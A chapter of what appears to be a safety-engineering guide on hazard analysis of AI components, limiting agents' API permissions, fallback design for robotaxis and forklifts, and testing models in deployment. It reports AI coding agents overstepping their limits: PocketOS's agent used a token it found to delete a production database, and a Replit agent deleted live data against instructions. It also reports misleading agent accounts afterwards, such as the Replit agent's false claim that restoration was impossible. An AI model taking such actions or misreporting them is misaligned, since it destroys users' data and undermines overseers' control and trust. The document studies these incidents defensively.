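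The model also suggested 10 to 15 safeguards for each hazard, and the researchers chose three hazards to develop further. They leave developers to judge what is relevant. Some of the 50 entries need correction. For example, one that begins "System lacks a centralized dashboard" names a missing solution instead of a hazard. Hong and colleagues present a single example to support a position, with no expert list of hazards for comparison, so readers cannot tell which hazards the model missed.

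Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, tested nine language models against engineers' answers on 3,000 cases they collected from car industry projects. All the cases involve a car that accelerates when it should not. For each case, a model had to describe the hazardous event and the people at risk, then rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. A fixed table in the car industry's safety standard converts these ratings into a risk class.

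The models mostly scored above 0.9 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but only about 0.2 for explaining how the malfunction leads to the hazardous event in the given situation. The best score for risk classes was 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that weights rare and common classes equally. The models often left out important details of the situation or misjudged how well people could control the car.

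Asking the models to write out their reasoning made them more likely to put cases that needed special safety requirements into the lowest category, which needs none. The rate of this error rose from 14.9% to 41.0% overall, and from 10.8% to 39.2% for the most serious class in the data. Another language model graded the written descriptions, but its grades closely followed those of certified engineers in a sample of 180. The test covers one malfunction, and newer models may do better. On this evidence, an engineer can use a language model to add hazards to a list but should not use one to decide which hazards are minor.

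A language model that helps with safety analysis is itself an AI component in an existing process. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and identifies hazards that include unlogged model calls, reports released with unresolved errors, and altered system descriptions that steer the analysis. It derives 29 rules from these hazards and links each rule to the point in the tool's code that enforces it. Engineers can also list hazards themselves before consulting the model, to see what it adds and what it misses.

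### Choosing and combining the methods

The choice depends on what the team needs to find out:

1. If the AI component can give, delay or cancel a command, start with STPA, because the system may be dangerous when nothing has failed.
2. If a safeguard depends on a particular sensor, brake or data source, use FMEA on that part and sort the rows by severity. Use the hazard contribution categories to find rows for the model.
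3. If data pass through a series of steps, as in training a model, use HAZOP on each step. Qi and colleagues consider it easier to carry out than STPA, so it also suits a team with little training.
4. If several safeguards protect against the same loss, or somebody quotes a combined failure rate, draw a fault tree and look for shared causes before multiplying anything.

To connect the results, the team should write the relevant STPA hazard beside each row of the other tables. Feiler and colleagues, who combine STPA with the aerospace methods, give the example of a temperature sensor stuck at zero, which may be hazardous only because of how the rest of the system uses its reading. A failure that leads to none of the hazards can wait. If a hazard has no failures listed with it, the team may have overlooked some, or the hazard may occur without any failure, like the forklift's late stop.

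## Limiting what an AI agent can do through existing software

The camera model in the invented warehouse can only confirm or cancel a stop, but an AI agent that operates other software may have hundreds of commands available. It often sends them through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program accepts from another. Many APIs were designed when only people and their scripts used them. Their designers could rely on an engineer to pause before a deletion or ask a colleague about an unfamiliar name, so they didn't have to turn these habits into explicit safeguards.

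After an agent deleted a customer's live database, the cloud company Railway wrote in *Changelog #0288* (2026), "A human hesitates before a bad command. An agent calls the next tool." This slightly overstates the difference, because people send bad commands too. Eleven days before that deletion, a Railway user lost live data by sending the same API command for the wrong storage volume (antjanlaban, *Postgress volume lost*, 2026).

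However, agents act faster than people. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, someone who took ten seconds to notice and stop it would lose more than 4,500 files. Agents are also harder to predict. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, argues that engineers know how to reason about their colleagues' behaviour, but that agents pursue goals in ways no colleague would and may become harder to understand as they improve.

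Suppose a warehouse gives an AI agent the supervisor's commands to start, pause and reroute forklifts. After a fault, the supervisor always checked the camera picture before restarting a forklift, although the software never required it. The agent sends "start" without this check as soon as the fault clears, when a worker may be kneeling beside the forklift, outside the scanner's field, to pull plastic wrap from a wheel. The engineers could let the agent pause and reroute forklifts but require a person standing at the forklift to restart it.

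### The PocketOS loss

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, which held live customer data. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a separate copy of the software for testing changes. Railway hosted the database on a storage volume.

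The left column of the table follows *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS.

| Event | Assumption it broke |
|---|---|
| In staging, the agent met a credential mismatch, meaning login details that did not match | An operator who gets stuck asks for help |
| It found an API token, a secret code that proves permission, in an unrelated file | People use a token only for its original purpose |
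| PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions | The person who creates a token knows what it can do |
| The agent sent one deletion call, and the API carried it out without asking for confirmation | Whoever sends a deletion has already checked it |
| The volume held production data | Work in staging affects only staging |
| The volume also held its own backups | A backup survives the loss of the original |

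The deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup PocketOS could still access was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer clients were still paying for accounts that no longer existed in the restored database.

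The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April. Crane wrote that it happened "yesterday afternoon" in a post dated 25 April in the copy in Jacobs (2026), *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page also gives 24 April. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

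The disruption lasted longer than the often-repeated figure of 30 hours. Crane wrote that "30+ hours" had passed since the deletion and that Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* refers to a 30-hour outage but also reports that recovery took two days. Crane announced the recovery in a message dated 27 April, which Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, the restoration itself took about an hour.

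### What the founder, the provider and the agent said

Crane blames Railway more than Cursor, because Railway's API deleted data without confirmation, its tokens could do anything, and its backups disappeared with the original data. Crane also argues that written instructions to a model cannot be the only safeguard, because nothing enforces them. In a comment quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, Crane later acknowledged that PocketOS had also made a mistake by keeping a production key on its computer.

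Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms most of this sequence. The agent found a token on the user's machine, and the API deleted the volume immediately, although customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in Railway's dashboard (its website for customers). Abdelwahab disagrees with Crane on two points. He says Railway did offer narrower tokens but PocketOS had one for its whole account, though he concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. He also says Railway kept "disaster backups" at another site and used them to recover all the data.

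Both companies had reasons to present themselves well, and Crane had already contacted lawyers. But they agree on the facts that matter most to a designer: the token had too much authority, and the deletion happened without confirmation or delay. Each company is partly right about the backups. Railway's *Backups* page still warns customers that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, but the recovery shows that separate copies existed.

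The agent's own explanation deserves much less weight. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. The agent wrote this after the deletion, for a user who wanted a reason, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that agents can produce text to appease users. Nothing shows that the reply describes what led to the command, although Crane treats it as a confession.

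The rule quoted in the reply prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, so it does not cover the deletion, which was a call to Railway. Engineers investigating such a loss should start with the record of commands, which both Crane and Abdelwahab reproduce.

### Replit and Kiro

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from Replit, a coding platform, had deleted a live database even though he had told it to make no changes. Lemkin restored the data despite a message from the agent that this was impossible. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate development databases from live ones automatically.

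The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had interrupted an Amazon cloud service for 13 hours in December 2025 by deleting and recreating the environment it was working on. Amazon rejected that explanation and blamed an engineer's misconfigured access permissions. It argued that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result.

Both explanations of the Kiro incident can be true, since the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent used them. Amazon's argument is a good reason to fix permissions for human and AI operators alike, but it does not show that an engineer with the same permissions would have been as likely to delete the environment.

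### Five ways to limit an agent

| Limit | Effect on the PocketOS loss | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| A token that can only change web addresses | Prevents it | More tokens to create and maintain |
| An environment that contains no production credentials | Prevents it | A second system to run, with realistic test data |
| A 48-hour delay before deletion | Lets PocketOS cancel the deletion | Storage, confusion and blocked work |
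| Approval by a person, enforced by the API | Prevents it if the person checks which volume it is | Slower work, broken scripts and careless approvals |
| A daily backup under separate control | Reduces the lost data from three months to a day at most | Storage and regular practice at restoring |

Limiting a token to one environment does not necessarily limit what an agent can do there. Railway's *Public API* page lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace (a team's set of projects) and for a single environment in a project. PocketOS would probably have needed a token for its production environment, because web addresses usually belong to a live service. Such a token can also delete volumes, according to 0xsikipon in *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes*, so choosing the narrowest token available might not have prevented the loss. The token also had to exclude deletion. DigitalOcean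 (2024), another cloud provider, lets customers choose which operations a token permits.

People may also return to broad tokens when narrow ones don't permit a task they need to do. 0xsikipon could not rename a volume with a project token, and the only workaround was a token with more authority. Railway advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access. Until November 2026, only a workspace token's creator could see or revoke it. Administrators can now see and revoke any such token in their workspace, according to Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026).

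PocketOS already had a staging environment, but the agent could read a production token from inside it. Separate environments need separate credentials, ideally on separate machines. Calling an environment "staging" or "a simulation" does not isolate it. In the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, the instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. A simple way to test isolation is to send a harmless request from staging to production and confirm that it fails.

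The opposite mistake is to treat a live system as a test. A Russian news article, Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It is my fault"), reports that an agent running Claude Opus 5 made this mistake and that its user could recover only part of the data from backups. However, an agent kept separate from production cannot investigate faults that appear only there.

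Delaying a deletion can prevent data loss whatever the reason for the deletion, provided someone notices in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been long enough. But PocketOS lost its data on a Friday afternoon, so the delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon. A company that closed for the weekend could have noticed too late, unless someone read the email Railway sends with a link for restoring the volume.

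Railway added the delay to its API within days of the loss, but the delay has caused some problems. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a user could not reinstall a service because the deleted volume still counted towards a storage limit. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon saw that a volume was still listed, concluded that the deletion had failed and kept repeating it. An agent could easily make the same mistake, so the API's response should show that the deletion is pending and when it will take effect.

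A delay also protects only against the commands it covers. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad describes losing a company's bookings and financial records to a command run inside the database, which left the volume intact. A reply on Railway's forum explained that Railway's disaster backups do not cover such cases. Other providers may offer no delay. Akamai's *Delete a volume* page warns that deletion cannot be undone.

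The default setting matters too. In an earlier post about Railway's code, Abdelwahab describes a function that deletes a volume immediately unless the request asks for a delay and includes certain details, such as the user's identity. A missing detail therefore leads to the more dangerous action. The forklift's original controller defaulted to the safer action, stopping the forklift when the scanner's wire broke.

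Confirmation has to come through a channel the agent cannot access. Crane suggests requiring the user to type the volume's name, or to approve the deletion by text message or email. An agent that can find a volume's identification number can probably also type its name, so only approval by text or email offers much protection, and only if the agent cannot read those messages. Requiring a person's approval would also block scripts that delete temporary volumes overnight. Railway's customers had built such scripts expecting the API to carry out any authenticated command.

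People also stop reading approval requests that they receive too often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes 200 calls a day, two of them deletions, and that one deletion in 500 is wrong. An engineer who has to approve every call will approve 50,000 calls for each wrong deletion, compared with 500 if only deletions need approval. According to The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, Cursor requires approval for each action through third-party tools, but users can switch this off for tools they trust, and often do. A check in the API would still apply when they have switched it off.

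With an independent backup, PocketOS could have restored recent data the same day, though the backup would not have prevented the deletion. Losing backups because they are on the same volume as the original is a common-cause failure, like that of Ariane 5's two reference units. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* guide recommends exporting a copy of the database on a schedule, because only such copies survive the deletion of a volume. Storage costs $0.015 per gigabyte a month, so 30 daily copies of 20 GB each would cost 30 × 20 × 0.015 = $9 a month. According to the guide, customers can keep the copies in another part of Railway, but an account-wide token might give access to them there, so a different provider is safer.

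The guide also recommends regularly restoring a copy as a drill, and recording how long this takes and how old the data are. Of the five limits, delays and independent backups are the best place to start, because nobody has to predict which command an agent will send. They protect data but cannot undo an email, a payment or a forklift's movement, so a team has to rely on narrow permissions and approval for those.

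### STPA for an agent's tools

A team can use STPA to decide which commands need limits. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to agents that use several tools, because a sequence of calls can be dangerous even when each call is harmless. In its example, an agent can list calendar events, change them and send emails. When a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues.

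Doshi and colleagues first list the people affected and what each values, then treat the opposite of each value as a loss. For example, the user values privacy, so disclosure of private information is a loss. Doshi and colleagues then turn the resulting requirements into four kinds of rule that software can check. The right column of the table applies the same kinds of rule to PocketOS.

| Kind of rule | Calendar agent | Possible rule for PocketOS |
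|---|---|---|
| Block | Never email details that are private to the recipient | Never delete a volume in production |
| Require | Email every attendee after changing an event | Make a backup before deleting a volume in staging |
| Allow | Send the first email to each attendee without asking | Read error logs in staging without asking |
| Confirm | Ask the user before including private information | Ask an engineer before deleting a volume in staging |

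Separate software would check each tool call before it runs, so the rules would not depend on the agent obeying them. To recognise a forbidden sequence, this software needs labels for what each tool can do, whether data are confidential and whether their source is trustworthy. Doshi and colleagues tested the idea with Alloy, a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length for one that breaks a rule. Alloy quickly found ways for private data to leak without the rules, but found none once they were added. The agent could still reschedule events and notify people under the rules.

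That result applies to a mathematical model of the agent. Doshi and colleagues have not yet built the software that would intercept real calls, and a wrong label could still let private data through. Rules can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious rule that would block all emails after the agent has listed the calendar's events. But the agent has to list events to find a clash, so this rule could block the emails that another rule requires.

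In the PocketOS case, the agent deleted the volume with a general-purpose command that can send any request to any address, not with a tool labelled "delete volume". To prevent this, checking software would have had to recognise the deletion inside that command, or the team would have had to stop the agent from contacting Railway this way. Doshi and colleagues focus on agents with one narrow task because such agents are easier to secure, and a coding agent that can type arbitrary commands is much harder to restrict.

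A more capable model would still need these limits. Crane stresses that PocketOS was already using what it considered the best model available. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the danger of people losing control of advanced AI, and derives the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed a model's actual capabilities and autonomy. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* attributes the hazards in its own tool to the software around the model, so changing the model would not remove them.

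For PocketOS, the unsafe control action is that the agent sends a deletion command for a volume that holds live data. One loss scenario is that the agent treats a production volume as part of staging, and another is that it copies the wrong identification number. Both lead to the same constraint on the API:

- **Requirement:** Railway's systems shall keep every deleted volume and its backups recoverable for 48 hours, whatever token or route the request uses.
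- **Test:** Create four volumes with sample data and backups. Delete one through the dashboard, one through the command-line tool, one through the API and one through the API with the user's details missing. Restore all four and compare the data and backups with the originals.

Before the loss, a test of the dashboard alone would have passed. The API would have failed, because it deleted volumes immediately.

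## Planning what happens when the AI stops or asks for help

A moving forklift needs a safe response within a fraction of a second, so its engineers have to decide in advance what it does when the AI component gives no answer, gives a doubtful one or asks a person for help. They can make the machine stop, hand the decision to a person, or switch to a simpler controller that they have checked thoroughly. Many systems combine these fallbacks, and each can cause harm in some situations.

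### Stopping or handing over

Stopping is a suitable fallback for a machine that is harmless when still, such as a forklift in an empty aisle. Developers of driverless cars call the stopped state at the end of a fallback a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term means only a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash, not necessarily one that minimizes it. A forklift that blocked an escape route by stopping across a fire exit would meet this definition.

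Handing over to a person works only if they are available and have the right information and enough time. According to a review by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, attentive drivers take about 1.1 to 1.6 s to respond to a hazard they expect, and 2 to 3 s to respond to an unexpected one at night. At 19 mph, a car covers 17 to 25 m in 2 to 3 s. Those drivers are already watching the road, unlike the operator in the Tempe crash. A remote worker also has to receive the request and interpret the camera images. A handover is therefore suitable only when the machine can wait safely for the answer.

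### The Simplex architecture

Switching to a simpler controller avoids the wait. Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller, which nobody can fully verify, runs the machine as long as a simple one could still take over and keep it safe. The design has four elements:

1. **Monitor:** At fixed intervals, it measures the state of the machine, using sensors that do not depend on the complex controller.
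2. **Switching condition:** A rule determines whether the simple controller could still prevent a loss if the switch waited until the next check.
3. **Backup controller:** If the answer is no, the simple controller takes over immediately. It does less than the complex one, but engineers can test or prove its behaviour.
4. **Margin:** The switching condition includes an allowance for everything that could happen before the backup takes effect.

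The monitor only has to detect when the AI component's choices are about to leave too little margin to recover, not assess whether those choices are sensible.

Suppose the invented forklift's engineers replace its driving software with a learned planner that chooses the speed. The monitor reads the wheel speed and the distance the scanner measures to the nearest object every 0.04 s. The backup controller brakes in a straight line at 2 m/s². The table shows how close an object can be before the monitor has to switch to the backup controller, if the forklift is travelling at 2 m/s and the planner could be accelerating it at 1 m/s².

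| Allowance | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Travel until the next check | 2 × 0.04 + ½ × 1 × 0.04² | 0.081 m |
| Reaction time of 0.1 s, now at 2.04 m/s | 2.04 × 0.1 | 0.204 m |
| Braking | 2.04² ÷ (2 × 2) | 1.040 m |
| Error in the scanner's measurement (assumed) | | 0.050 m |
| Total | | 1.375 m |

The scanner's field reaches 1.5 m, so the monitor can switch in time, with 0.125 m to spare. On a wet floor that halves the deceleration, the total stopping distance rises to about 2.4 m, and the monitor would detect an object too late. The planner would then have to keep the speed below about 1.5 m/s, the same limit the engineers already set for a raised load.

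The camera model that can cancel a stop reverses the Simplex arrangement, because it lets a learned component overrule a simple one. A Simplex design would let the planner drive freely within the limit but never let it release the brakes.

If the planner and the monitor both rely on the scanner, dust on its lens can make both fail (a common-cause failure). The monitor also needs a stricter condition for returning control to the planner than for taking it away, or the forklift may switch back and forth between the planner and the backup. The hardest problem is defining which states are recoverable. A short formula is enough for a forklift and a stationary object, but on a public road, whether a state is recoverable depends on what other people will do next. A backup that only brakes also can't prevent the harm that a stopped vehicle can cause.

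Cruise's cars had a related system with more levels. Software continuously checked critical hardware and software for malfunctions and assigned the car a "degraded state" based on how well it could still drive.

| Degraded state | Remaining ability | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full, with a harmless fault | Finish the shift |
| 2 | Full, with a tolerable fault in a safety system | Complete the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
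| 3 | Reduced performance | Pull over to a safe place at the roadside |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Use the secondary system to slow gradually and steer out of high-risk areas |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

These checks looked for malfunctions, whereas a Simplex monitor checks whether the machine can still avoid a loss. A car with no malfunction could misread a scene without entering any degraded state.

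### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's driverless cars request help from a remote agent when they are uncertain. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an agent that it is safe to go, and wait for a reply.

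This check dated from the service's early days. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted soon after the outage, that the check had worked well in smaller outages. Agents can promptly answer the few requests caused by a single broken signal, but a blackout can cause cars all over the city to send requests at once.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. The city replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The timeline combines the two accounts.

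| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 PM | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 PM | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 PM | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 PM | Requests rise well above their usual level, and agents take longer to answer |
| 5:14 PM | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
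| 5:43 PM | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew; one is still on hold at 5:53 PM |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 PM | The city receives the largest number of reports about the cars |

Suspending the service stopped new rides but did not clear the streets, because the cars still had to park or return to a depot. The backlog also can't explain every incident, because firefighters had to move the car at the substation more than two hours before requests surged.

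Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or responders retrieved the car in the rest, at most 64 cases. This is consistent with the count of at least 63 retrievals that SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported after a public hearing in March 2026. SFCTA also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this appears to confuse stops with vehicles.

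Waymo cautions that some of the stops had causes other than dark signals, such as heavy traffic, erratic drivers or a congested merge. Dividing the 1,593 stops by the more than 7,000 dark signals the cars crossed would therefore not give a failure rate. The 96% figure counts a car that drove on after two minutes the same as one that blocked a lane for forty. Waymo did not publish how long the stops lasted and, according to SFCTA, declined to tell the hearing how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

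The city's evidence partly fills this gap. SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, one of which was 41 minutes late. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, including most of one 53-minute call. Responders moved at least four cars themselves, although Waymo knew of only two.

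SFMTA acknowledges that it cannot use its records to fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the outage. It also thinks its count is too low because staff put their work ahead of documenting incidents. The hotline had failed before, during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls over 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith objects to the fallback itself. Smith wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard, so that a car cannot meet the definition by pausing in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. Smith also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent's answer can do little for a blocked car until the car in front moves.

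### Fixes and regulation after the outage

Waymo has added internal alerts for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights, and can now mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo director told the hearing that cars in such a region need not contact remote assistance at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also said at the hearing that it was giving hotline staff more training and sorting problems by priority. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes another company official's promise to keep a line of communication open at all times during large events.

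Marking a region replaces many separate answers with one, so the number of requests no longer grows with the number of cars. But it also removes a human check from every dark intersection in the region. The command to mark a region could come too late, cover the wrong streets or remain in force after the power returns, so Waymo would need to analyse it as carefully as the answers it replaces.

California has since tightened its rules. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. When local officials declare an emergency zone, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. Some provisions take effect in stages.

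Companies must also report each "vehicle immobilization", including how long it lasted, whether it blocked responders and whether it involved several of their cars at once. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the term covers only a car in an active lane that somebody has to retrieve or drive. Most of the blackout stops would therefore not count, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves.

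Later regulatory actions have concerned other matters and have not determined why the cars stopped, so the backlog explanation still rests on Waymo's own account. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a September proposal in the same proceeding as the two filings, does not list the outage among its issues. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV barred Waymo from freeways later in the year because of incidents in construction zones.

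### How a backlog grows

Waits can become long even when requests exceed capacity only slightly. As of February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The calculation below uses that number of agents, but its rates are assumed and do not describe the night of the outage.

If each agent takes 30 s per request, 70 agents clear 140 requests a minute. Suppose 160 arrive each minute and waiting cars make no new requests. The backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600 after half an hour. A new request then waits about 4.3 minutes (600 ÷ 140) before an agent looks at it.

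| Requests a minute | Backlog after 30 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | No lasting backlog | Short |
| 150 | 300 | 2.1 minutes |
| 160 | 600 | 4.3 minutes |
| 180 | 1,200 | 8.6 minutes |

Between the second and fourth rows, requests rise by a fifth and the wait quadruples. The backlog also remains for a while after requests fall. If they fell from 160 to 120 a minute, the agents would need another 30 minutes to clear the 600 already waiting.

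These figures hold only if new requests arrive at a constant rate. In a fixed fleet, requests would slow as more cars stopped, because a stopped car does not reach another dark signal. Suppose 829 moving cars produce 160 requests a minute, or one per car every 5.2 minutes of driving. If agents answer 140 a minute, the queue levels off at about 100 stopped cars, each waiting about 45 s, including the agent's 30 s. If crowded intersections doubled the agents' time to 60 s per request, about 470 cars would be stopped at any moment, for nearly 7 minutes each. A company that plans for the number of requests therefore also needs to measure how much longer each one takes in an emergency.

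The order in which agents answer requests also matters. If they answered in order of arrival, a car blocking an ambulance could wait behind hundreds that were blocking nobody. Smith suspects that inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests are a wider problem in the industry and can cause longer delays than a shortage of agents alone. Smith presents this as speculation about Waymo.

Senator Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate the autonomous vehicle industry's use of remote staff, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). His office argues that a car with nobody behind the wheel needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup.

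### The Cruise crash

Cars caused harm in San Francisco's blackout by staying where they were, but pulling over can also cause harm. On 2 October 2023, in the same city, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her too and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

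The most detailed public account of the crash is the report that Cruise filed in January 2024. Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine Cruise's dealings with regulators, and Cruise hired Exponent to investigate the technical causes. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, used both parts of the report to reconstruct what happened.

| Seconds after contact | Event |
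|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph; its software detects a collision but places it on the car's side |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | A front wheel slips as the pedestrian's body resists the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect, with the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds put the car into a degraded state, and it begins to stop |
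| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Exponent traces the car's second movement to its software mistaking a frontal collision for a side collision. Just before contact, the lidar sensors used to locate a collision could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side collision the car was programmed to move to the outermost lane and stop there. It was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software did not classify its position as a suitable place to stop.

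Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Each of the car's actions followed from its design and the data it had, so the checks for malfunctions had nothing to detect at first. The checks helped only because the pedestrian's body disturbed the wheels. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Cruise paid for the investigation, Exponent relied on the company's data, and the public version blacks out much of the section on how the car chose its response to a collision. Exponent's central finding was still unfavourable to Cruise. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

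The first impact is more disputed. Exponent believes a human driver would probably not have avoided it. Koopman emphasises Exponent's finding that the car could have avoided the pedestrian entirely by braking 0.78 s before contact, just as she landed in its lane. The car would have had to react immediately, but it sent its braking command about half a second later.

The 0.05 s between stopping and moving again matters more for the design of a fallback. Remote staff existed partly to help in unusual situations, but the car moved again before they could assess this one. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move.

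That rule would not have required better sensors. Cruise's software had registered the collision, and when choosing a response it treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. It misjudged where the person was, but that would not have mattered if the car had stayed in place after any contact with a possible pedestrian. However, under this rule a car that had hit a traffic cone would also block its lane until somebody looked at the pictures. In a citywide emergency, requests to check the pictures would join the same queue as all other requests.

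A self-driving car that is unsure about a traffic light and has not hit anything should usually leave the lane if it can do so safely. But if it may have hit a person, it should not move until someone has checked, even if it is blocking traffic. A single instruction to "reach a minimal risk condition" does not distinguish between these cases.

### A fallback plan for the forklift

The engineers of the hypothetical forklift can make this distinction by writing a separate fallback for each situation and specifying who or what may end that fallback. They add a bumper that detects contact and mark parking bays beside the aisles.

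| Situation | Fallback | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| The camera model gives no answer | The safety controller keeps braking | The scanner reports a clear field for 2 s |
| The planner leaves too little room to stop | The backup controller brakes | The monitor measures more than the switching distance for 2 s |
| The scanner's signal fails | The forklift stops and stays where it is | A technician repairs the scanner |
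| The supervisor does not answer a question within 60 s | The forklift drives to the nearest bay at 0.5 m/s if its field is clear, and otherwise waits | The supervisor answers |
| The bumper registers contact | The brakes hold, whatever other commands arrive | A worker at the forklift checks around and underneath it |

The last row has to take priority over the others. Otherwise, a forklift that had hit somebody could wait 60 seconds for the supervisor and then drive to a bay.

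The engineers should also check the plan against an event that affects every forklift at once. Suppose the warehouse has ten forklifts, a power cut darkens the aisles, and all ten ask the supervisor for help. If the supervisor takes a minute to answer each request, the last forklift would wait ten minutes. Under the plan, most would instead set off for a bay after 60 s, so the warehouse needs enough bays for the whole fleet, and the routes to them must not cross the fire exits.

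## Testing the model inside the system that will run it

Suppose the supplier retrains the invented forklift's camera model on images of people in reflective vests and reports an excellent test score. The forklift's engineers want to know whether they can now let the model cancel a stop. But the supplier measured the score on a different computer, with different software, from those used in the warehouse. The engineers need to test the model on the computer that will run it, connected to the equipment it will affect.

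### Why a test score does not carry over

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights. An inference engine is the software that loads the weights and does the arithmetic, and different engines take different shortcuts to save time. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open language models on five engines and a reference program, keeping the weights, prompts, settings and type of processor the same. On a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.5% with the reference program and 61.9% with the Ollama engine.

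Most of the differences were much smaller. On the same problems, the scores of another model, Qwen3 30B, varied by less than 0.1 percentage points. But engines with similar scores can get different problems right. The DeepSeek model's vulnerability to prompts designed to bypass its safeguards also varied by 8.9 points between engines.

Pape and colleagues trace the differences partly to the engines' default settings and partly to rounding. A language model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If a rounding difference reverses the ranking of two almost equally likely tokens, the rest of the answer can change.

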